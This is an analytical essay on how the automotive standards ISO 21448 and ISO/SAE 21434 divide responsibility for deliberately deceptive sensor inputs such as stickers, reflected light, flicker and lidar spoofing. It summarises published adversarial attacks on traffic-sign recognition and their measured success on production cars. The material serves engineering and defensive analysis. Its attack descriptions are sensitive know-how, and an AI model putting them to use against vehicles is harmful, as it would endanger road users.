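# Deliberately misleading sensor inputs to vehicles: safety of the intended functionality or cybersecurity?

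## What do the two standards cover, and how does each one work?

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving functions sense the road through cameras, radar, satellite navigation and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Software turns the measurements into a model of lanes, signs and other road users, which the car uses to steer and brake. The model can be wrong even when every part of the car works as designed. For example, a car may drive straight through a junction because its software has not recognised the stop sign. The cause could be wet snow on the sign, or a sticker that somebody deliberately put there with a pattern that makes sign-recognition software report a speed limit.

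The danger at the junction is the same whether snow or a sticker makes the car misread the sign, but two international standards divide the causes between them. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but still perceive or decide badly, including because of snow. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, which seem to include a sticker designed to deceive. Safety engineers use the first standard and security engineers use the second, and they mean different things by "safe enough". A safety engineer can look up how often it snows, drive test cars through a winter and argue that misread signs are rare enough. Past frequency is a poor guide to the sticker because a person chooses the sign, the day and the pattern, so a security engineer estimates how hard the trick would be to carry out and how much harm it would do. If each group thinks the sticker is the other's job, the car may go on sale without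 either kind of test.

The camera image does not always show whether the cause was natural or deliberate. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes a deliberate alteration that imitates natural snow, and an engineer with only the picture would have trouble telling the two apart. Software finds the outline of the sign in a photograph, and a mask then confines the artificial snow to chosen parts of the sign.

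### Two kinds of deceptive input

A *deceptive input* is anything someone puts in front of a sensor, or sends into it, to make the vehicle misperceive the road. It can take effect at two points.

In a *scene deception*, the deceptive input is a real object, marking or image in the world, and the sensor records it accurately. In the sticker example, the camera takes an accurate picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it, but the software that classifies the picture makes an error. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) describes one such method, Robust Physical Perturbations, in which an algorithm computes a visual pattern that still works under different physical conditions. A stop sign that carries the pattern is misclassified as a speed-limit sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) presents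 the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems, rather than laboratory models. The test used stop signs and 25 mph signs, with three published methods that had already made software miss real signs without the attacker knowing its inner workings.

In *signal spoofing*, an attacker sends energy into the sensor so that the measurement itself is wrong. For example, a lidar measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing the echo. An attacker who shines a second laser into the sensor at the right moment adds a false echo, and the lidar registers a surface where the road is empty.

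A few techniques don't fit clearly into either one. Many cameras read out an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers fast enough can put stripes across a sign in the recorded image that people at the roadside do not notice. The light falls on a real sign, but the stripes exist only in the camera's measurement. The review lists this "rolling shutter" technique with shadows and stickers among the attacks on sign recognition.

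### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

The division between the two standards starts from an older one, ISO 26262, which covers *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Typical malfunctions include a broken camera cable or a programming error that loses images. The standard's *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA) rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen (exposure), and how well the people involved could still avert it (controllability). ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. A camera system that meets its specification but cannot read a snow-covered sign has no fault in this sense.

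ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers systems that have no fault but are insufficiently specified or perform insufficiently. *Safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from these shortcomings, which are called *functional insufficiencies*. Examples are a specification that omits an uncommon road sign and a sensor with too short a range. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a practical reason to agree, because it found no way to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept in the presence of sensor noise using only that standard's measures.

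Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which covers the electronic systems of series-production vehicles from concept to decommissioning. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope and refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for them.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the danger | A fault | A functional insufficiency | An attack |
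| How the car misses a stop sign | The camera cable breaks | Snow covers part of the sign and the software does not recognise it | An intruder on the car's internal network deletes the message that reports the sign |
| Main analysis | Rating of hazards by severity, exposure and controllability | Search for insufficiencies and the conditions that expose them | Rating of threats by impact and attack feasibility |

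The sticker belongs partly in the middle column, because it works through the kind of limitation listed there, and partly in the right-hand column, because a person placed it with the kind of intention listed there.

### The SOTIF process

ISO 21448 applies to functions, such as automatic emergency braking, whose safety depends on correct awareness of the surroundings derived from complex sensors and algorithms. It covers driving automation from Level 1 (the system helps with either steering or speed) to Level 5 (the car drives itself anywhere).

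The standard describes harm as the result of a chain of causes. A *triggering condition* is a condition of the driving scenario that turns a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. That behaviour causes harm if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. In the snow case, the triggering condition is the snow on the sign, and the insufficiency is the software's limited ability to recognise partly covered signs. A second source of information can prevent the harm. If a digital map also records the stop sign, the camera's error can cause an accident only when the map is wrong too. ISO calls this a multiple-point insufficiency, as opposed to a single-point insufficiency, where one element's error is enough.

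The team first specifies the function, its sensors and their known limits. It then lists what the whole car could do wrong, such as braking without reason or failing to stop. The team may drop a hazardous behaviour from the list only if every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Unintended braking stays on the list because the driver behind cannot always avoid a collision. For each remaining behaviour, the team sets an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk it will treat as reasonable. It might require the function to do at least as well as comparable existing systems, or to prevent more harm than it causes.

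The next step is to search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) did this for the US road-safety regulator, applying the standard's 2019 forerunner to a generic system that keeps its lane and changes lanes on highways. Starting from four hazards, they found 59 potential triggering events related to the limits of sensors, algorithms and other parts of the system, and another 22 related to user behaviour. They also listed 126 possible countermeasures. Some ideas came from the categories in the US database of fatal crashes, such as a car that follows the vehicle ahead where lane markings are missing and so copies an erratic driver's swerving. The study involved no simulation or road tests, so it does not show how often any of these events would occur.

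The analysis includes *reasonably foreseeable misuse* by users, which is use that the maker did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, a driver switches on a highway function in a city, and the car does not react to a stop sign. Such misuse can itself be a triggering condition. The standard also covers misuse that does not cause the system's error but prevents the driver from correcting it, such as falling asleep while supervising the system. It does not cover *feature abuse*, a deliberate action that clearly violates a system's intended use. The experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed made the same distinction, and they considered it feature abuse when a driver attaches an object to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands.

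The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether the developers know of a scenario and whether it is hazardous:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

Snow on signs is an area 3 scenario until someone identifies it. If a winter test drive exposes the problem, the scenario moves to area 2, and a remedy that works moves it to area 1. Developers do not need to search for area 4 scenarios. Most of the difficulty lies in area 3, because a team cannot count scenarios it has not found, and the experts in the same study thought it unlikely that any developer would ever find them all.

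Area 2 requires design changes. To handle the snow, a team could retrain the software on snow-covered signs or add map data. It could also prevent the function from running in heavy snowfall, or have the vehicle hand control to the driver with enough warning. After each change, the team updates the specification and repeats the analysis.

The team then has to validate that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion. It runs targeted tests of known hazardous scenarios in simulation, on a track or on the road, varying conditions such as the amount of snow. It searches for unknown hazardous scenarios with methods such as random inputs and long drives in ordinary traffic. The team translates the acceptance criterion into a *validation target*, such as a distance the car must drive without a certain error.

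This is expensive because the test drive must be very long. If all vehicles travel a distance *M* in a year and have *A* accidents of the relevant type, human drivers cover an average of *B* = *M*/*A* between accidents. If errors occur independently and at a constant average rate (a Poisson distribution), a car that averages one dangerous error per distance *B* has a probability of e^(−*τ*/*B*) of finishing a test drive of length *τ* without any. To bring that probability down to 5%, *τ* must be about three times *B*. Becker and colleagues quote a rate of 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles on US highways, which makes *B* about 23 million miles and the error-free test drive about 70 million. Betschinske and colleagues consider targets derived in this way infeasible at higher levels of automation, yet they found no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads. A design change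 during testing may also force the team to restart the count.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. These assumptions fit errors caused by snow better than errors caused by stickers, though snowfall is also clustered in time. Someone who learns that a sticker pattern works can put it on ten signs the same night, and the resulting errors would violate both assumptions.

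After release, the developer monitors cars in the field, partly to check whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate. ISO added this phase in the 2022 edition.

### The cybersecurity process

The core of ISO/SAE 21434 is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method for rating a threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is. In *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method with a headlamp system, an example from the standard's annex.

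The analysis begins with the *item*, the component or set of components that implements a function of the vehicle. Here it consists of the headlamps' power switch, the control units that operate it, and a camera that detects oncoming cars so that the system can dip the beam. The team then looks within the item for *assets*, things that have value or contribute to value. One asset is the message that triggers the switch to turn the lamps on. Each asset has one or more *cybersecurity properties*, attributes worth protecting such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. The relevant property of the lamp message is integrity, meaning that nobody has forged or altered it.

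The team then describes the harm and its possible cause separately. In the *damage scenario*, the lamps go out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and it hits a tree. In the *threat scenario*, a spoofed signal destroys the integrity of the lamp message. (The spoofed signal here is a false message on the car's internal network, not a spoofed sensor input.) An *attack path*, or "attack", is a set of deliberate actions that realises a threat scenario. In the case study, the attacker gets into the navigation unit through its Bluetooth connection and works through a chain of control units until a false command reaches the lamp switch. The item also includes the camera that watches for oncoming cars, but the case study's attack on the camera's data enters through Bluetooth too, rather than through the lens.

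Analysts can work down from a threat scenario to the paths that might realise it, or up from known flaws. In ISO/SAE 21434, a *weakness* is a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a *vulnerability* is a weakness that can be exploited as part of an attack path. The standard's first example of a weakness is a missing requirement or specification, which is very close to one of the two kinds of functional insufficiency in ISO 21448, although the two standards use these terms in separate processes.

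Once the team has listed the paths, it rates the impact of each damage scenario on road users and the feasibility of each path, and combines the two into a risk value. The next step is to decide how to treat the risk. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists four options: avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. A carmaker could avoid the headlamp risk by leaving out the Bluetooth connection, or reduce it by having the switch check that each message is authentic. If the company retains a risk based on an assumption, it records the reasoning in a *cybersecurity claim*, which it can then monitor.

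Cybersecurity validation differs from SOTIF validation. The team has to confirm that its cybersecurity goals are adequate and that the item achieves them. It can look for gaps with penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attacks. Kilometres driven without an incident provide little evidence of security, since one working attack path is enough to defeat a goal.

The process continues after the sale for as long as the maker supports the vehicle. The company collects reports of new attack techniques, identifies which ones concern its products, analyses the vulnerabilities, and responds to incidents with measures such as software updates. Carmaker and supplier must agree on who does which part. The agreement matters for perception because the supplier, rather than the carmaker, often builds the camera and its software.

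### Voluntary standards without a pass mark

Neither standard is law. SAE International, the engineering association that published ISO/SAE 21434 jointly with ISO, calls use of the standard "entirely voluntary". ISO says on its web page for the standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), that regulation and industry expectations are increasingly making it a de facto requirement. The main regulatory pressure comes from UN Regulation No. 155. Breier and Hou note that this regulation requires a cybersecurity management system and a vehicle-level risk assessment for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model.

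A company conforms to either standard by carrying out activities and documenting them. Neither standard sets a fixed level of robustness, such as the share of snow-covered or stickered stop signs a car must recognise, or how much effort a deception must take before the risk is tolerable. ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes no particular technology. By its own description, ISO 21448 is an argument framework with guidance. Its notion of unreasonable risk refers to society's moral concepts, so each developer has to choose and defend a number. For cars at Level 3 and above, where the system does all the driving while engaged, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the risk criterion for the whole vehicle down into performance targets for components such as the camera. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds the standard vague on how to do this.

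Neither standard will have a new edition soon. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the new cybersecurity standard to start in 2026 and take three years or more. Until the new editions are published, carmakers have the 2021 and 2022 editions to work with.

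## What do the texts say about deliberate deception?

A car that misreads a stickered stop sign seems to fit the opening of the scope clause in ISO 21448, because nothing in the car is broken and the performance of its sign-recognition software is insufficient. A few short phrases about deliberate acts later in the clause determine whether the hazard stays in scope. If they exclude it, a chain of definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 determines whether that standard covers it. The scope clauses and definitions of the two standards do not mention stickers, projected images or adversarial patterns, so engineers have to reason from general terms and can reach different answers.

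### The exclusions of 2019 and 2022

ISO first published SOTIF guidance in 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448, a "publicly available specification" that it withdrew when the full standard came out. At the end of the 2019 scope clause, ISO classed "intentional alteration to the system operation" as feature abuse, which it excluded. The clause did not mention cybersecurity, but in the introduction ISO acknowledged that security risks can also cause hazardous behaviour and excluded security too.

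The 2019 phrase doesn't specify what a person has to alter. A driver who rewires a sensor alters the system itself, while someone who puts a sticker on a sign changes only how the system operates, because the car now reads a speed limit and drives on. If that counts as altering the "operation", the sticker was feature abuse under the 2019 phrase, even if the person who placed it had never sat in the car. The specification's definition of misuse suggests a narrower meaning, because it excludes "deliberate system alterations", which sounds like tampering with the vehicle.

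In the 2022 scope clause, ISO replaced this sentence with exclusions for "cybersecurity threats" and for "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". The second is now the meaning of feature abuse. The older phrase about altering the system's operation, which limited the whole document in 2019, now appears in a note to the introduction and limits only what counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

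The new wording of feature abuse is about use, so it fits a driver who fools the hands-on sensor in the steering wheel. A person at the roadside with a sticker is not using the car's sign recognition in any ordinary sense, and the word "clearly" sets a high bar. However, the clause does not restrict who performs the action, and one could argue that showing a sign-reading function a sign built to fool it clearly violates the function's intended use. The wording better supports the view that the sticker is not feature abuse, but this is an inference. If it is right, only the exclusion of "cybersecurity threats" can take the sticker out of scope.

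ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, but "cybersecurity threat" is not one of them. Its only normative reference, meaning a document whose content counts as part of the requirements, is the vocabulary of the functional safety standard ISO 26262. The security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is not a normative reference, and it uses the term "threat scenario" instead. A safety engineer can therefore give "cybersecurity threat" an everyday meaning, such as anybody who deliberately tries to make the car do harm, which puts the sticker out of scope. The engineer can also take it to mean whatever ISO/SAE 21434 would recognise as a threat scenario, in which case the scope of the safety standard depends on how the security standard is read. The second edition of ISO 21448, now in draft, may not help, since its registered scope repeats the exclusion of deliberate actions.

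### Intent in the definition of misuse

ISO also changed the definition of misuse between the two versions. In 2019, a note excluded only deliberate alterations of the system. The 2022 note also excludes "use of the system with the intention to cause harm", so what counts as misuse now depends on motive as well as conduct.

Deliberate misuse can still fall within the definition. One of the 2022 examples is a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt while the car drives itself, which is usually deliberate. This matches ordinary usage in product safety. The general definition in *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), includes both intentional and unintentional misuse. ISO 21448 departs from that definition only for tampering and malice.

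A sticker that somebody places to cause a crash therefore cannot be misuse under the 2022 definition. The standard can still cover it, because misuse is only one kind of triggering condition, and the definition of "triggering condition" does not restrict how the condition came about. A scenario can include the acts of any person in it, and a scene's surroundings include traffic signs. A stop sign with a sticker on it is thus a condition of the scene, whether or not anyone has misused anything.

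The 2019 specification's term "erroneous pattern", defined as an input that can trigger unintended behaviour, would have suited the sticker even better. ISO dropped the term in 2022, when it reworked the definitions to clarify the model of how hazards arise.

### Nine causes of hazardous events

Table 1 in the introduction to ISO 21448 lists nine causes of hazardous events and the standards that cover them, grouped by whether the cause is inside or outside the system. The right-hand column below applies each row to the stickered stop sign.

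| Cause | Standards that ISO names | Does the stickered sign fit? |
|---|---|---|
| *Inside the system* | | |
| Electrical or electronic faults | ISO 26262 | No, nothing is broken |
| Functional insufficiencies | ISO 21448 | Yes, the software's recognition is limited |
| Poor design of the human-machine interface | ISO 21448 and a European statement of principles | No |
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 | Yes, if a trained model reads the sign |
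| The technology itself, such as a lidar beam that injures eyes | Specific standards | No |
| *Outside the system* | | |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | Doubtful, and not if the aim is harm |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 | Only if the limit in perception is a vulnerability |
| Active infrastructure, messages between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448 and three others | No, a painted sign transmits nothing |
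| Vehicle surroundings, including passive infrastructure and weather | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and standards on electromagnetic interference | Yes, on the plain words |

The row for ISO/SAE 21434 covers only deliberate acts that exploit a security vulnerability. A person who drops a brick from a bridge onto a car acts deliberately and causes serious harm, but exploits no such vulnerability. To put the sticker in this row, an engineer first has to show that the car's trouble with the pattern is a security vulnerability, and ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how to show this.

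Four other rows could cover the sticker, and all of them list ISO 21448. The row for functional insufficiencies fits because the software's recognition is limited, and the row for AI-based algorithms is a narrower version of it. Misuse by other road participants is the weakest candidate. The 2019 version of the table listed misuse with confusing interfaces, as a cause inside the system. In 2022, ISO moved it outside the system and added other road participants, so the table now covers misuse by more people, even though the definition excludes more motives. Even someone who placed the sticker as a harmless joke would have to be "using" the car's system, and that person might have left hours before the car arrived.

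The row for vehicle surroundings is a better fit. Signs are passive infrastructure, and the row doesn't distinguish between faded, snow-covered and altered signs. It would be hard to apply if it did. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the software read it as 80 km/h. A window across the street could accidentally reflect a similar patch of light onto the sign. That accidental patch clearly belongs in this row, and so does the deliberate one unless the attack row takes precedence. ISO does not state which row takes precedence.

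The row for AI-based algorithms is new in the 2022 table. The introduction to the standard also gives a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as an example of what can make a fault-free system hazardous, and adds that this matters especially for machine learning. Sensitivity to a computed pattern is such a lack of robustness. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* acknowledges that researchers usually treat such patterns as a cybersecurity issue, but argues that SOTIF work should take malicious signs and obstacles into account because they are part of the environment in which automated cars operate.

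The grouping into inside and outside causes suggests a way to divide responsibility for the hazard. Every SOTIF hazard needs an insufficiency inside the system and a condition, often outside it, that activates the insufficiency. Snow on a sign therefore belongs in two rows, one for the software and one for the surroundings. The sticker could likewise belong in both the AI row and the attack row. Safety engineers would then remain responsible for the software's weakness, and security engineers would deal with the person who exploits it.

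This division is sensible, but it goes beyond the text. ISO presents the table as an illustration and does not explain how to combine rows. The scope clause has more authority. It excludes cybersecurity threats from the standard and makes no exception based on the weakness a threat exploits.

### The broad reading of ISO/SAE 21434

On a broad reading, the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 seem to cover the stickered stop sign. A weakness can be a defect or a "characteristic", and a characteristic can be something nobody would call a defect, such as a trained model's tendency to confuse certain patterns. People can exploit that tendency with a sticker, so on this reading the tendency is a vulnerability and the sticker is an attack.

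Other parts of the standard support this. Its scope includes the interfaces of the car's electronic systems, and a camera is an interface with the road in the ordinary sense of the word. The general considerations describe security analysis as exploring what adversaries "with malicious intent" might do, and they don't require the adversary to touch the vehicle or its network. The standard also requires the team to describe the item's operating environment, which for a camera that reads signs includes the signs. According to a note in clause 9.3, in the copy of the standard on Vicky's Page, a student's website, this description can help the team find threat scenarios and attack paths.

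A weakness is a vulnerability in the standard's sense only if it can be exploited as part of an attack path, whose deliberate actions must realise a threat scenario. A threat scenario is a potential cause of the compromise of a cybersecurity property of an asset, so exploiting a weakness on purpose is not enough to make it a vulnerability. For every threat scenario, clause 15.4 requires the team to record the targeted asset, the compromised cybersecurity property, and the cause of the compromise. Anyone who wants to treat the sticker as an attack must identify all three.

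*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the standard's method to a camera-based perception module in a car at Level 3 or above. In one threat scenario, an attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle, and the neural network in the car behind detects an empty road. The paper lists the asset as the "perception outputs" and the compromised property as integrity. In another scenario, the attacker places a specially made object in the scene. The asset is then the sensor data, and the stated cause is malicious noise that the object adds to the data.

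The sticker entry is the more convincing of the two, because the network's output is wrong and a wrong output has arguably lost its integrity. The object entry misdescribes a scene deception. When a camera accurately photographs a strange object, its data contains no noise, and the error arises later, when software interprets the picture.

Even under the better entry, only intent separates a security problem from a SOTIF problem. If a wrong output means lost integrity, the car loses integrity every time it makes a mistake, including when the cause is snow on a stop sign. The definition of an attack path does require intent, so the broad reading can survive, but that condition is easy to overlook. The threat ratings by Pavlitska and colleagues, for example, include an entry that describes a SOTIF triggering condition. The entry lists only a shift in the data that leads to a detection failure,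 with no attacker. They rate its feasibility as medium because the input is rare, but ISO/SAE 21434 rates feasibility by the effort an attack takes, not by how often something happens.

Other work adopts the broad reading without defending it. Gupta and Passerone treat the input to a vision system as one of three attack surfaces, along with its data and its model, and assess each type of attack by its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. They don't ask whether an accurate picture of a false sign affects any of these properties. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the image-processing pipeline of car cameras, follows the standard's steps for rating risk but does not identify threat scenarios separately, because the published attacks it draws on already supply them. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it skips the step at which a security engineer could object that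 a particular sticker is not an attack in the standard's sense.

### The narrow reading

The narrow reading begins with the cybersecurity property. Breier and Hou insist that a threat scenario must state which property of which asset is lost, for example that a diagnostic key is no longer confidential. Many analyses don't do this. The technique that causes the loss, such as measuring a chip's power consumption to work out the key, belongs to the attack path. "Somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign" describes a technique, so by this rule it cannot serve as the threat scenario, and the team still has to state what the car has lost.

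ISO/SAE 21434 does not define confidentiality, integrity or availability in its list of terms, so engineers take definitions from elsewhere. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains integrity as data being complete and intact, without unauthorised or accidental modification. The picture of the stickered sign meets this definition because it reaches the software exactly as the camera took it. Confidentiality is not affected either, since the car reveals no secret.

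The same work adds other properties that analysts use in practice, including authenticity, which means proof that information comes from its stated source. A false sign does not clearly violate authenticity, because the software receives an image, and that image does come from the car's own camera. The sign itself is a forgery, made to look like the road authority's, but ordinary painted signs have no signature for a car to check.

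Availability is less clear-cut. In the same account, it means that data or a system is accessible when needed. A sign-recognition function that misreads one sign is still running, and if that counted as unavailability, so would every other error. But some scene deceptions do reduce availability in a strict sense. Pavlitska and colleagues list the threat of an attacker using flickering lights to slow perception. If the result then arrives too late for the car to brake, the data was not accessible when needed, even though the camera recorded every frame accurately. Under the narrow reading, this case would count as an attack, but the sticker still would not.

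Under the narrow reading, the sticker compromises no property, so there is no threat scenario. Without one, the deliberate actions form no attack path and exploit no vulnerability, and the sticker falls outside the attack row in the table of ISO 21448. A manufacturer could also use this reading of the text to deny that a perception error is a vulnerability.

Even on the narrow reading, the manufacturer can't ignore the matter. Clause 8.5 lets a team decide that a weakness is not a vulnerability if analysis finds no attack path, or if an attack would be extremely hard to carry out, but the team must give a rationale. The standard suggests researchers as one source of security information, so a published experiment with stickers can start the process. A company that conforms to the standard and has recorded the weakness should therefore have a document that explains why it is not treating the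 weakness as a vulnerability.

### Which steps are interpretation?

Both readings are compatible with the view that the model's confusion is a weakness, since the definition is wide enough to cover it, that placing the sticker is a deliberate action, and that a threat scenario needs a compromised property. They differ on what "integrity" means. In the broad reading, perception loses its integrity when somebody causes it to be wrong, while in the narrow reading, integrity means that nobody has altered the data. Neither assumption is in the definitions of ISO/SAE 21434.

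Some of the surrounding text favours the broad reading. The list of cybersecurity properties begins with "include", so it is open, and the definition requires only an attribute that can be worth protecting. A company could therefore add the correctness of perception to the list without contradicting the standard. Clause 15.4 also suggests finding threat scenarios by considering malicious uses that could result from foreseeable misuse or abuse. ISO 21448 excludes abuse, so this suggestion gives security engineers a reason to cover at least some of what the safety standard leaves out.

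The best evidence for the broad reading is an example in the same clause, in which an attacker sends false messages to the brake control unit. The messages lose their integrity, and "thereby" the braking function loses its integrity too. Evidently, functions as well as data can have integrity. If so, a sticker that makes the car drive through a junction might compromise a driving function's integrity even though all the data is intact.

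A defender of the narrow reading can point to the word "thereby". In the example, the function is compromised because somebody forged the messages, whereas nobody forged any data in the sticker case. This is a fair objection, but a single example cannot show that forged data is always necessary. The text supports the broad reading somewhat more, because the narrow one requires bringing in a definition of integrity designed for data and then explaining the example away. However, the standard lets a team protect the correctness of what the car perceives without clearly requiring it to.

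Stretching the property too far is also a danger. *Improving the identification of damage and threat scenarios in ISO/SAE 21434* (Ruddle, Devaraj and Martin, 2023) treats identifying these two kinds of scenario as a problem in its own right and proposes ways to distinguish them more clearly. In the sticker example, the damage scenario is that the car drives through the junction and hits somebody. If the threat scenario is that "sign recognition loses its integrity", and this means only that the car didn't recognise the sign, then it restates the first part of the damage instead of giving a cause. A more useful entry would specify what makes the output wrong, for example that the classifier changes its answer when a printed pattern covers a small part of the sign. A team can test that and design a countermeasure.

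### How the two sets of terms fit together

The choice of reading also affects the safety side, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats without defining the term. If both teams take it to mean a threat scenario under ISO/SAE 21434, the security team handles the sticker under the broad reading, and the safety team handles it under the narrow one, as a condition of the vehicle's surroundings that exposes a functional insufficiency. Either arrangement is coherent. The sticker falls outside both standards only if the safety team excludes every malicious act as a cybersecurity threat while the security team accepts only acts that alter data, and each team could defend that reading of its own standard.

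ISO/SAE 21434 requires a company to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and to set up communication with them. The examples in clause 5.4.1 are information technology security, functional safety and privacy. The list is not exhaustive, but a company that worked only from the examples would leave out SOTIF.

*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) avoids the dispute by treating ISO/SAE 21434 as a risk management standard that excludes specific attacks. It then evaluates sensor attacks through the SOTIF process. This reading of ISO/SAE 21434 goes too far, because the standard requires teams to analyse threat scenarios to identify the attack paths that could realise them, and those paths consist of specific actions.

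The wording matters most for weaknesses that only a computed pattern exposes. If a car has trouble with any partly covered sign, snow is enough to bring the problem into the SOTIF process, and better training on covered signs may also help against some stickers. Another car might read snowy, faded and dirty signs well and fail only on a sticker whose pattern an algorithm has optimised. Under ISO 21448, an insufficiency is only "potential" until a team has established that a triggering condition can turn it into hazardous behaviour. If the safety team excludes the sticker as a cybersecurity threat, this second car has no triggering condition that could confirm the insufficiency. If the security team then finds no compromised property, the limitation isn't a vulnerability either.

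## Is a sticker or a projected image an attack on the vehicle?

The dispute over definitions matters because computed patterns can work on more than laboratory software. Researchers have tested altered signs and projected images on production cars, and have tested written instructions on driving models and a small robot vehicle. All are scene deceptions, but they differ in how well they work outside the laboratory and how closely they resemble things a car meets by chance. Both differences affect which standard fits.

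### Stickers and patches on signs and roads

The sticker problem became widely known in 2017, when Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues published the Robust Physical Perturbations method. In *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, Schneier (2017) remarked on how subtle the changes to the signs were. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions.

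The best-known demonstration came from the security company McAfee in February 2020. Its researchers had designed four stickers to confuse a webcam classifier, and the same stickers confused the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Tesla models. They then removed stickers until only a short strip of black tape remained on one digit of a 35 mph sign, which the camera read as 85. When the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, the car began to accelerate towards that speed.

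Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, lists the limits of this result. The camera chip was old. The cruise control also responded to the car ahead, so the tape could not make the Tesla drive into stopped traffic. McAfee briefly tested a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera, and the tape did not fool it. However, Stumpf estimates that up to 5.7 million vehicles from several brands had the old chip, and he found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on the other brands. He also mentions a 2019 experiment in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab used stickers on the road to make a newer Tesla change lanes.

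Each of these demonstrations involved only one or two vehicles. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, gives a better idea of how far laboratory success carries over to commercial cars. The team tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), giving five functions to attack. An attacker cannot look inside a commercial system, so the team computed its patterns on substitute research models. Combining three published methods with two substitute models gave six patterns for each function. Each car drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and an attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

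The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations of function and pattern, 28 had no effect in any run, and the other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. That is a success rate of 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. The 6.67% figure obscures the consistency of the two successful patterns, which a carmaker would want to know about. One of them came from a method whose original paper reported a success rate below 20% on unfamiliar models. A laboratory rate, high or low, evidently predicts little about how a method will perform on a particular car.

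Part of the explanation may be that some cars store the signs they detect. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because a single correct detection is enough to store the sign, whereas a false sign has to work only once. Suppose an approach contains *m* stretches, each just long enough to store a detection, and the deception works in each stretch independently with probability *f*. The hiding sticker then succeeds with probability *f*^*m*, and the false sign with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. With *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%.

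The team used this model to recalculate how well the three methods hide a stop sign from the research models they target:

| Method | Average success per image | Estimated success over a whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (Robust Physical Perturbations) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory can't fully explain the results, though. The one car without it also resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while the car that two patterns fooled does have it. The slow test drive may also have helped the cars. A car that detects signs from 30 metres and needs one second to store one gets about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. By the same formula, a sticker that works 90% of the time in each one-second stretch would hide the sign in about 24% of the slow approaches and 79% of the fast ones. The test also left out stickers that make software read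 one sign as another. With those, the outcome would depend on which reading the car keeps.

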